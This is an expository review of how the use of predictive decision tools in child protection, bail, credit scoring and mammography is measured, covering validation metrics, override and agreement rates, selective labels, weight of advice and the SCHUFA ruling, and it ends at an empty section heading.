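# From accurate predictions to actual decisions: how the use of automated tools is measured and observed

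## What a validation study shows and what it leaves out

Hospitals, courts, police forces and welfare agencies use predictive tools to help with individual cases. These computer systems turn the data on a case into an output, such as a score, label, alert, recommendation or draft answer. In most of these settings, a person or team (the decision-maker) still formally decides. For example, a radiologist reads the mammogram, a judge sets bail, and a caseworker decides whether anyone will visit the family. The decision-maker also has other information, and can follow the output, overlook it or go against it.

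Validation tests how well a tool's outputs match the true outcomes. Use is everything a decision-maker does with an output, including opening, reading, weighing, following, ignoring or citing it. Researchers can complete a validation study without involving any decision-makers, so its results don't measure use. How much a tool changes decisions depends on whether people look at it and trust it, so an inaccurate tool may change many decisions while an accurate one changes none. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, note that most empirical research evaluates algorithms in isolation, as if they replaced the human decision-maker, although in practice they usually supplement one.

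### Three tools in child protection and the courts

Much of the field research on how automated tools are used concerns a few tools. Two of them help child protection staff decide whether to send a report of suspected maltreatment for investigation (screening in) or close it without one (screening out).

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to predict from hundreds of data elements how likely a child is to enter foster care after a report, according to the county's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Call screeners see the prediction as a score from 1 to 20, where 20 is the highest risk. They combine the score with their own judgement to decide whether to investigate.

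A suburban county near Denver introduced the Douglas County Decision Aide in February 2019. The tool uses the same scale to score the likelihood that the child will be removed from home within two years (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*). A team of caseworkers and at least one supervisor sees the score only after reaching a screening decision. In the randomised trial, staff decided half of the referrals with the score and half without it (Centre for Social Data Analytics, *Douglas County Decision Aide*).

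In Kentucky, pretrial officers compute a risk score for arrested people that estimates how likely they are to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. A 2011 state law requires judges to consider the resulting risk level when they set bail.

### How researchers validate a tool

In a validation study, researchers usually run the tool on past cases, using the data that were available when each case came in. They then compare the outputs with what happened afterwards, such as whether the patient had cancer or the defendant came to court. When the cases come from a hospital or county that contributed nothing to building the tool, the test is called an external validation, which is harder to pass.

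Suppose a tool scores ten old reports of suspected maltreatment from 1 to 20 and flags every report with a score of 11 or more. Four of the ten children later entered foster care, and their reports had scores of 18, 15, 12 and 6. The reports for the six who stayed at home had scores of 14, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 2.

Sensitivity is the share of cases the tool flags among those with the outcome. Here it flags three of the four, or 75%. Specificity is the share it leaves unflagged among cases without the outcome. Here it leaves five of the six unflagged, or 83%, and the one false alarm is the child with a score of 14. Both figures depend on the cut-off. If the county lowers the cut-off to 6 without changing the tool, sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 50%.

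The area under the curve, or AUC, does not depend on choosing a single cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible cut-off. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. The ten reports contain 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The scores of 18 and 15 each exceed the scores of all six cases without the outcome, 12 exceeds five of them and 6 exceeds three, which makes 20 pairs out of 24 and an AUC of 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ordering 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a tool can have a high AUC and poor calibration. For example, far more or far fewer than 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk may fall ill.

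All of these measures presuppose a true outcome, which is less certain in social services than it sounds. In 2017 the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette described the Allegheny score as a prediction of re-referral or removal from home. In the county's 2019 methodology, the target is foster care placement, and on its current public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, it is "harm within two years". Placement and re-referral are actions taken by agencies, courts and people who report concerns, and they are used as proxies for harm. A high AUC on placements shows only that the tool predicts placements. In Douglas County, Vaithianathan and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also comparing the scores with separate records of severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents.

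The same team ran its model on old Douglas County referrals and found that staff had screened out a large proportion of the children with the highest scores and screened in a large proportion of those with the lowest. The score summarises a family's history but leaves out the current allegation, which the screening team has to judge, so these decisions were not necessarily mistakes that the tool would correct. The exercise also didn't show whether staff would have decided differently if they had seen the score.

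### From the screen to the action

A tool's output can affect a case only if it reaches the decision-maker, who must then open it, understand it, weigh it against everything else and act. Any of these steps can fail. Someone also has to record what happened, or nobody can study it later.

A tool can fail before the decision-maker sees its output. In November 2018 the emergency department of a large academic hospital in Quebec began a pilot of a system that questioned patients on a tablet and wrote a medical history from their answers. Petitgand, Motulsky and colleagues (2020) followed the pilot through 20 interviews, ten meetings and 15 hours of observation in *Investigating the Barriers to Physician Adoption*. The system could not exchange data with the hospital's records, so nurses and clerks had to print each history and hand it to the physician. They were already overworked and often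 did not print it, so the physician did not see the history, however accurate it was. The hospital had also restricted the questionnaire to English- or French-speaking outpatients without certain impairments, which further reduced the number of histories.

Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026), in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, call this a "decision point disconnect". It is one of eleven mismatches they identified between tools and care work, based on fieldwork in an English falls-prevention programme, 22 earlier studies of tools in use, and workshops with practitioners.

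Timing can have the same effect as a missing printout. Douglas County's tool depends on a state system that matches records overnight, so the score arrives a day after the call, too late for urgent cases. In the western US county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a technical constraint meant the score could appear in morning screening sessions but not afternoon ones. In the process evaluation published by Allegheny County (2019), several call screeners complained that scores were slow and that the tool sometimes timed out.

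Staff may also leave an available output unopened. At Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands, emergency staff had a dashboard that estimated each patient's probability of admission and updated every five minutes. They had to open it separately from the patient record at the start of each shift. *Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* summarises a 2026 study in which Raven, de Hond and colleagues surveyed staff after four months. About half of the respondents rarely used the dashboard and 17% never did, though these percentages are rough because only 25 people answered. The model kept its predictive performance and calibration throughout, so inaccuracy does not explain the low use.

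Even when a tool's output reaches its users, they may struggle to interpret it. The Quebec physicians found the computer-generated histories adequate for a broken leg but poor for patients with several complaints, who made up most of their work. They had to work out which symptoms in a long list were active and which were related to the visit. The developers rearranged the document to resemble a physician's reasoning, but the share of histories with annotations stayed at around 30%. This counts against the developers' view that failure to print was the main problem, although physicians who seldom received histories also had little chance to get used to them. Users can also be confident in a wrong interpretation. Reinmund and colleagues watched staff in the falls programme treat the factors that mattered most in a prediction as a guide to which services to offer, although the model had no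 information about what would help.

Decision-makers can err in two ways when they weigh an automated output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output without checking it against other available information. The opposite error, neglect of good advice, is discounting or ignoring a correct output that would have improved the decision. The Quebec pilot showed at least the risk of both. Two physicians reported that a history had led them towards the wrong diagnosis, and that they would have made a serious error if they had not questioned the patient again. Word of such errors spread, and some colleagues became persistently sceptical of the system, so they were protected from its mistakes but also lost the benefit of its correct outputs.

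Douglas County had to choose between these dangers in deciding when to show its score. Staff worried that a team that saw a high score at the start would screen the child in without further thought, but showing the score early might also save time and reduce confirmation bias. After a four-week trial of both orders, the county chose to show the score at the end. This guards against automation bias, but the team sees the score only after making up its mind. A worker may also be right to set a score aside. Reinmund and colleagues point out that child-welfare workers may be concerned with immediate danger, while the tool predicts re-referral over a longer period.

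A decision-maker who accepts an output may still be unable to act on it. The nurses in Leiden saw the value of an admission forecast for planning but had no authority to admit anyone, and a high probability did not trigger a bed reservation. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) explains that Pennsylvania law requires staff to investigate every report in the legal category of child abuse, so the score can affect screening only for other reports, such as those of neglect and truancy. These made up 79% of referrals in 2017, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). For some referrals the tool also proposes an automatic screen-in, a default that staff can override. Between December 2016 and November 2018 they accepted it 61% of the time, but this figure doesn't show how much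 the tool influenced them, because they might have investigated some of those families anyway.

Records of how people use these tools are often incomplete. An annotation on a Quebec history is good evidence that a physician had the page in hand, but a blank page may have been read closely or never collected from the printer. When a team decides first, then sees a score and reconsiders, a file with only the final decision doesn't show whether the score made any difference.

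### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Breast screening provides a long record of what can happen as a tool moves from validation into practice. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether a mark needs follow-up. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* notes that the agency requires radiologists to interpret the images before they look at the marks. Medicare, the public insurance programme, increased its payments for CAD in 2002. Radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008.

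The early results were encouraging. Freer and Ulissey's 2001 study, described in the same review, found that CAD raised the number of cancers detected by 19.5%, while the share of women called back for more tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. The software detected 40 of 49 lesions, and the radiologists detected 41. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) reports that in a reading test with 19 radiologists, the radiologists identified cancers in 42.1% of readings with CAD, up from 32.2%, but also raised more false alarms. A test set differs from a clinic's daily list, though. Radiologists in Freer and Ulissey's clinic rejected 97.4% of the software's marks, which deserved more attention than the detection rates because it meant that most of the work of using CAD was dismissing marks.

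Results differed in community practice. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes two studies by Fenton and colleagues. In the first, on mammograms from 1998 to 2002, radiologists using CAD were less accurate overall. In the second, published in 2011, CAD increased recalls without improving sensitivity. A defender of CAD could reply that many of these images were on film and that radiologists were still learning to use the software.

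In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared digital mammograms read with the software to those read without it. The mammograms came from 323,973 women, and 271 radiologists at 66 facilities had read them between 2003 and 2009. The study used tumour registries to identify which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

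| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity, 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The overall differences in sensitivity and specificity could be due to chance, and this remained true when the researchers excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD. The last row is more troubling. It compares the same radiologists with and without CAD, so the result can't be explained by better readers working at clinics without the software. The odds that a given radiologist would catch a cancer were about half as high with CAD as without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). But the interval barely excludes 1, which would mean no difference. The radiologists in this subgroup also read most of their mammograms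 with CAD, and may have used it for the harder images. Lehman and colleagues advised caution about this result.

A plausible mechanism is automation bias by omission, in which the reader takes the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing is there. In an earlier reader study, Taplin and colleagues found that radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal when CAD had left it unmarked. A test of how many cancers the software marks cannot detect this bias, because the harm depends on what radiologists do in the cases the software misses.

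Newer systems based on machine learning have done better, in a different role. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and also marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds after a clear result, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did, but the reduction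 could be due to chance. Earlier analyses showed a 44% lower reading workload with AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

This is much stronger evidence than CAD had when it spread through American clinics, but it concerns the whole arrangement. Sorting examinations by risk has an effect whether or not a radiologist pays attention to the marks, and the outcome rates do not separate that effect from the effect of the marks.

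Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, reviewed 54 randomised trials and classed 40 as positive. The 17 trials of systems that recognise patterns in images and signals showed consistent gains in diagnostic accuracy, but results varied across the 15 trials of tools that forecast events or recommend actions, depending on how well the tool fitted into the workflow.

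### How seldom studies report use

The literature on a tool often contains nothing about whether clinicians use it. Two decades after computer-aided detection (CAD) was approved, Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019) observed in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* that many studies had examined its diagnostic accuracy, but its implementation had been "largely overlooked".

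The pattern is similar for newer tools. Waldock, Guni and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, reviewed 50 studies from 17 medical specialties. Three quarters relied on retrospective data, and only 16 included an external validation. Thirty-two (64%) reported technical performance but nothing about workflow or adoption. Six studies reported usage rates, which ranged from 45% to 89% of eligible cases, and four reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, which ranged from 12% to 38%.

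These counts are uncertain because the review contradicts itself. A later passage gives the share of purely technical studies as 92%, with no study reporting adoption rates and only one reporting an override rate. The ranges for usage and overrides are therefore doubtful too. In either version, at least 44 of the 50 studies do not report how often clinicians used the tool.

Accuracy figures are also harder to interpret without knowing how often clinicians open the tool. If clinicians open a tool in 89% of eligible cases and its sensitivity is 80%, it can alert them to about 71% of the patients who have the condition. If they open it in 45% of cases, it can alert them to 36%. Both estimates assume that the cases in which they open it are typical.

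## Measuring use: agreement, overrides and influence

Once staff have opened a tool's output, the easiest thing to measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the output. Every other case is an override. An agency can count both by comparing two columns in a database. These figures alone don't show whether the overrides improved the decisions, or whether the people who agreed with the output would have decided the same way without it.

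### How overrides change accuracy

Suppose a tool has a yes-or-no output, such as "release" or "detain", and someone later learns the right answer in every case. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *o* the share of cases in which the decision-maker overrides it, and *w* the share of those overrides that correct an error. Because there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or introduces one.

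Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, split the accuracy of the tool and the accuracy of the final decisions into parts:

tool accuracy = correct outputs followed + correct outputs overridden

decision accuracy = correct outputs followed + wrong outputs overridden

The two lines share their first term. To get from the tool's accuracy to the accuracy of the decisions, one therefore subtracts the correct outputs that the decision-maker overrode, *o*(1 − *w*), and adds the wrong ones, *ow*:

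decision accuracy = *a* − *o*(1 − *w*) + *ow* = *a* + *o*(2*w* − 1)

Overrides raise accuracy only if *w* is above one half, that is, if most of them correct an error.

Suppose the tool is right in 84% of cases and the decision-maker overrides it in 10%. In 1,000 cases, the tool is right in 840 and wrong in 160, and the decision-maker overrides it in 100. The accuracy of the final decisions depends on how many of those 100 overrides are in cases where the tool was wrong.

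| Overrides | *w* | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Decision accuracy | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16% | 16 | 84 | 77.2% | 90% | 90% |
| Well aimed | 70% | 70 | 30 | 88% | 56% | 96% |
| Only of correct outputs | 0% | 0 | 100 | 74% | 100% | 88% |

The agreement rate is 90% in every row, but the decisions are four points more accurate than the tool in one row and ten points less accurate in another. An agency that knows only the agreement rate can't tell whether its staff's decisions are more or less accurate than the tool's.

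A person can be better than chance at spotting errors and still lower accuracy. Random overrides correct an error 16% of the time, because 16% of the outputs are wrong. Someone whose overrides correct an error 40% of the time does much better than that but still lowers accuracy from 84% to 82%. Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them correct errors, which is harder with a more accurate tool because its errors are rarer. A person who overrides more than 32% of this tool's outputs will always do worse than the tool alone. Even if they catch all 160 errors, they must also overturn more than 160 correct outputs.

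Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the same point with ten decisions and a tool that is right in seven of them. A person who follows seven of the ten outputs may be 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% accurate, depending on which seven they follow. Likewise, a final accuracy of 70% is compatible with following anywhere from 40% to 100% of the outputs.

It is therefore hard to name a correct level of reliance (how far people let the output determine the decision). *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a standard acceptance rate, and describes several ways of defining excessive reliance. One is an acceptance rate above the tool's accuracy. By that definition, all three decision-makers in the table rely on the tool too much, including the one who improves on it. Another is accepting wrong outputs more often than correct ones, which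 only the decision-maker in the last row does. The second definition is better because it considers which outputs people accept as well as how many, but it still doesn't count the person who overrides at random as relying too much.

Agreement can also rise without any visible benefit. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct, such as missing court or being arrested again, changed little.

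### Agreement without influence

People may often agree with a tool and make accurate decisions without being influenced by it. For example, a judge may reach the same conclusion as an algorithm because both relied on the defendant's four missed court dates. Influence is the difference between the decision a person makes with the tool's output and the one they would have made without it, so measuring it requires evidence of what people decide when they can't see the output.

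Suppose a county uses a tool that scores every report of suspected maltreatment but shows staff the score in only some cases. Staff make decisions that match the score in 90% of cases when they see it and 88% when they don't. The county could truthfully say that its staff agree with the tool nine times out of ten, but showing the score raised agreement by only two percentage points. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) similarly criticises research that measures reliance only by alignment with a tool, because alignment alone does not show how the advice affected people's behaviour.

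The two-point rise in agreement is a net figure, which can hide larger changes in opposite directions. In 1,000 cases, staff disagree with the visible score in 100 and would have disagreed in 120 had it been hidden. Seeing the score may have moved them from disagreement to agreement in 20 cases and changed nothing else. Or it may have moved them to agreement in 70 cases and to disagreement in 50 others. An experienced screener who distrusts the tool might, for example, look harder for reasons to close a report that has a high score. The net change is still 20 cases, but in the second scenario the score changed 120 decisions. At the extreme, all 120 disagreements could have become agreements while 100 agreements became disagreements. The two agreement rates are therefore compatible with the score changing anywhere from 2% to 22% of decisions.

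These possibilities are very different for the families concerned. If the 70 changes towards the score are mostly improvements and the 50 changes away from it are mostly mistakes, the county could benefit from finding out what discourages staff from following the score. If it saw only the two-point difference, it would not know there was anything to investigate.

Some researchers exclude cases in which the person would have agreed with the tool anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a decision-maker chooses the tool's recommendation when it differs from their own. Laboratory researchers can apply this definition by asking participants for an answer before showing them the tool's output, but people at work seldom record a first answer.

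*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to measure the influence of advice without knowing people's first answers, by comparing a group that received advice with one that did not. For each case, the share of the control group that disagreed with the tool is the potential for change. The researchers divide the actual difference between the groups by this potential. In the county's example, only 12% of decisions could have moved towards the score and the net movement was two percentage points, so the overall ratio is about 17%, which describes the score's influence better than the 90% agreement rate does.

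This method also hides some differences between cases. When a group moves away from the advice, the researchers set the acceptance rate for that case to zero, which treats a reaction against the tool as if people had merely ignored it. They also enter a zero when everyone in the control group already agreed with the tool, which lowers the average as much as if everyone had refused the advice, even though nobody could have moved toward it.

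Researchers can also detect influence in the workplace by comparing cases with and without the output. Field trials create this comparison by hiding the output at random. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 40% in marginal cases. An agreement rate could not have shown this effect, because it includes every lenient decision that matches a lenient recommendation, even those the judge would have made anyway.

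### Outcomes that nobody observes

The override formula assumes that someone eventually learns the right answer in every case. In bail and child protection, this is often impossible. A defendant held in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether they would have come to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study also determine which cases have a known outcome (the "label"). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it arises wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child protection, where agencies observe foster care placement only for reports that staff screened in.

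Outcomes are missing only for overrides in which the judge detained the defendant. Suppose a judge overrides 100 recommendations in 1,000 cases. In 60 of them, the tool recommended detention and the judge released the defendant. Forty-five of these people came to court and did not offend, so those overrides corrected errors. The other 15 overrides introduced errors. In the remaining 40 cases, the tool recommended release and the judge detained the defendant, so no one can know how these people would have behaved if released. If all 40 would have missed court or offended, *w* is 85%. If none would have, it is 45%. With *o* at 10%, the formula gives a change in accuracy of between −1 and +7 percentage points, so we can't tell from the records whether the judge did better or worse than the tool.

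This problem is smaller in breast screening, because cancers that radiologists miss are usually diagnosed later and recorded in tumour registries. There is no equivalent record of the crimes that detained people would have committed if released.

One response is to report the whole range, as in the example of the 40 detained defendants. This requires the fewest assumptions, but the range may be too wide to be useful. To narrow it, researchers must make assumptions about the missing cases.

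Researchers may assume that the recorded data capture everything that matters. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions under which they can estimate a single value. Detained and released defendants with the same recorded characteristics must be equally likely to offend, and judges must release at least some defendants of every kind. The first condition fails if the judge sees something that is not in the data, such as a defendant who arrives drunk or a mother who promises to drive her son to court. The paper then offers only a range, and only for certain ways of weighing errors.

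De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for selective samples often fail even when everything relevant is recorded. If judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind to learn from.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using this consistency to train models. Where experts reliably make the same decision about a type of case, researchers can use that decision in place of the missing outcome. They must assume that experts who agree are right and do not merely share a prejudice. A later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), tested a version of the method in simulations with different assumptions about the experts' shared bias. It worked best in every simulation except the one that represented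 its known weakness. The difficulty is greater when measuring overrides, because researchers would be judging staff against their colleagues' opinions.

When outcomes are missing, researchers can sometimes use a fault in the tool to assess overrides. Chouldechova (2022) and her co-authors studied a tool for child maltreatment hotlines that had shown call workers some incorrectly calculated risk scores. Researchers can check whether staff override these scores more often than correctly calculated ones, without knowing what happened to any child. But they have to assume that the corrected score is more accurate than the one shown, and the test covers only calculation errors, although a correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a family.

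### Comparing judges who release more and fewer people

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) relies on the close-to-random assignment of defendants to judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released many more of them than others.

Angelova and colleagues started with the defendants whose risk scores fall at or below some cut-off, whom the algorithm would release. Suppose judges who release 80% of this group see misconduct among 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 14%. Extending this trend suggests that the rate would be 16% if everyone in the group were released. This gives an estimate for the algorithm without observing the detained defendants. They repeated the calculation for many cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate,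 then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate separates skill from leniency. If a judge overrides the tool only because she wants to release more people, her misconduct rate will match the algorithm's at that higher release rate. When the number of releases is fixed, a judge who releases one more person who goes on to offend must also have detained one more who would not have, so the misconduct rate reflects both kinds of error.

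Overriding the algorithm raised pretrial misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges underperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% outperformed it. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court administrator could not have told them apart by counting overrides. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to factors such as mental health and substance abuse, while the others gave more weight to demographics.

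The two main assumptions behind these results are that the line continues in the same way beyond the most lenient judges and that the researchers correctly identified what judges are supposed to achieve. Angelova and colleagues obtained similar results with differently shaped lines, and when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated bounds for everyone else, so it is hard to attribute the poor average to the method. The finding about the successful minority is less certain. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that the study included only 62 judges, so 10% is about six people.

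Other evidence is consistent with the unfavourable average. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from earlier experiments that people usually depart from algorithmic advice in the wrong cases, even when the advice improves their predictions overall. Agencies therefore need to test in each setting whether staff catch the tool's mistakes. Confirming that staff sometimes override the tool isn't enough, because they may do so when it is right.

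### When an override serves another aim

All of these calculations treat the tool's target as the right answer. But decision-makers may have other legitimate aims, so a decision that the formula counts as an error may be the one they should have made.

Suppose a caller reports one evening that a toddler is alone in a flat. The family has no history with the agency, and the tool gives it a low score for placement in foster care within two years. The screener overrides the score and sends someone, who finds the child, reaches a grandmother and arranges help. The agency never places the child in care. A researcher who judges decisions by placement would count the low score as correct and the override as a mistake, even though the override was right for the child's safety that evening. The visit may also have prevented a placement, in which case the decision changed the outcome that researchers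 later use to judge it.

Reinmund and colleagues call such differences "mismatched objectives" and trace many of them to the design stage. Developers may choose the target early to suit managers' priorities, such as long-term savings, before considering what frontline staff have to decide. A low agreement rate may mean the agency chose the wrong target, in which case more training in how to read the score would not help.

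*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) observes that accuracy may not be the most important goal of a judicial system, and that a judge may need to override a recommendation because of errors in the data or unusual facts in a case. Two judges may also agree that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court but disagree about whether that justifies weeks in jail. Simple accuracy gives a missed hearing and an unnecessary detention the same weight. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes an alternative in which evaluators assign separate weights to the harm from outcomes, such as a new crime, and the harm from the decisions themselves, such as detention. Evaluators can then account for disagreements like the one between the two judges, provided that someone is willing to state the weights.

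Other aims don't justify every override. If staff can name a new aim whenever a decision turns out badly, nobody can ever find them wrong. This is less of a problem in the bail study, because judges in that city must by law consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also found similar results under several definitions of misconduct, including one weighted by social cost. Child protection staff may consider a wider range of aims, so a researcher who wants to judge their overrides first needs to know which aims the agency accepts and how staff recorded their reasons at the time.

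### The SCHUFA ruling

The difference between producing a score and using it can also have legal consequences. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sells banks and other businesses scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held about her and to erase some of it. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions.

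Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's calculation of a score can itself be such a decision if the third party that receives the score, such as a bank deciding whether to grant a loan, "draws strongly" on it. The scoring is then unlawful unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that authorises it with suitable safeguards.

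The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally would not have the information to explain it. The ruling closes that gap, but it makes the legal status of a score depend on how the lender uses it. An agency could calculate scores in the same way for two lenders and fall under Article 22 only for the one that relies on them heavily.

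The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly" and does not measure how banks use the scores. The judges relied on the description by the German court that referred the case, which said that a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

That description concerns agreement between low scores and refusals, which is more relevant evidence than an overall agreement rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants have low scores and a bank refuses 97 of them. It also refuses 300 of the other 900 because their incomes are too low. Decisions match the score in only about 70% of cases, although hardly anyone with a low score gets a loan. But even 97 refusals out of 100 don't prove that the score caused the refusals. Applicants with low scores may also have low incomes and large debts, and the bank might have refused many of them for those reasons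 without seeing the score.

The bank's own lending rules could be the most direct evidence of how much the score influences its decisions. If its software rejects everyone below a certain score before an employee sees the application, there is little doubt that the score decides those cases. Where employees do decide, records could show whether they have the authority to approve a low-scoring applicant, how often they do so, and what other information they open before refusing one. Researchers could also compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, who should be almost alike in other respects. A sudden jump in refusals at that point would be good evidence of influence, at least for people near it. Angelova and colleagues found a similar pattern in bail decisions, with release rates falling sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Cases in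 which SCHUFA corrected a mistaken score would also help, if the bank then reconsidered the same application with nothing else changed.

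## Laboratory experiments with decision-makers

In a laboratory, researchers can measure a tool's influence by asking for each decision twice. The participant reads a case, gives an answer, sees the tool's output, and then keeps or changes the answer. Psychologists call this design a judge-advisor system, and they also use it to study how people take advice from each other. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used it. Researchers can also choose cases with known answers and decide how often the tool is wrong, so they avoid the missing outcomes that complicate studies of bail and child protection.

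When the answer is yes or no, researchers learn little about a tool's influence from cases where it agrees with the participant. In a trial run with ten students for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), nobody changed an answer that the advice confirmed. The main experiment therefore showed advice only when it contradicted the participant. This saves time, but participants learned that any advice meant disagreement. In an office, a tool usually scores every case.

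The answer people give before seeing the tool's output is also a less reliable baseline than it seems. In the experiment reported in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who saw an algorithm's risk assessment every time began to imitate its past predictions in their first answers. The tool was then influencing both answers, so the change between them understated its effect. Asking for a first answer can also alter how much people rely on the tool's output.

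### Weight of advice

For numerical answers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the participant moved as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone first estimates 40, receives advice of 70 and settles on 50, the weight is 10/30, or one third. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the fraction upside down, which would turn this one third into 3.)

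A participant who lowers an estimate from 40 to 35 when the advice was higher has a negative weight. In *GPT has become financially literate* (2023), where participants estimated the monthly payment needed to reach a goal, the researchers followed a common practice and moved values outside the range to the nearest limit. This changes the negative weight to 0, the same weight as for a participant who ignored the advice.

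Weight of advice is the share of the gap between a person's first estimate and the tool's advice that the person closes when revising. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that this measure can give different results from the distance between the final estimate and the advice, because one captures movement and the other closeness. For example, if the advice is 70, a person who goes from 40 to 68 and a person who goes from 67 to 68 both finish two points away. The first person's weight of advice is 0.93 (28 of 30 points), while the second's is only 0.33 (1 of 3 points) because they nearly agreed with the tool from the start.

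Studies typically report a mean weight on advice of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, which also repeats an older warning that such a mean can hide a mixture of strategies. Ten people who each move 30% of the way toward the advice produce the same average as three who copy it and seven who ignore it. An agency would want to know which group it has, because only the second includes people who accept whatever the tool puts out.

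Weight of advice, which measures how far people move their estimates toward a recommendation, is well established in research on advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 independent samples. But only one of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used the measure. Most of those experiments asked participants to choose between categories, and a participant can't move part of the way from one category to another, such as from "release" to "detain".

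### Right to switch, right to stay

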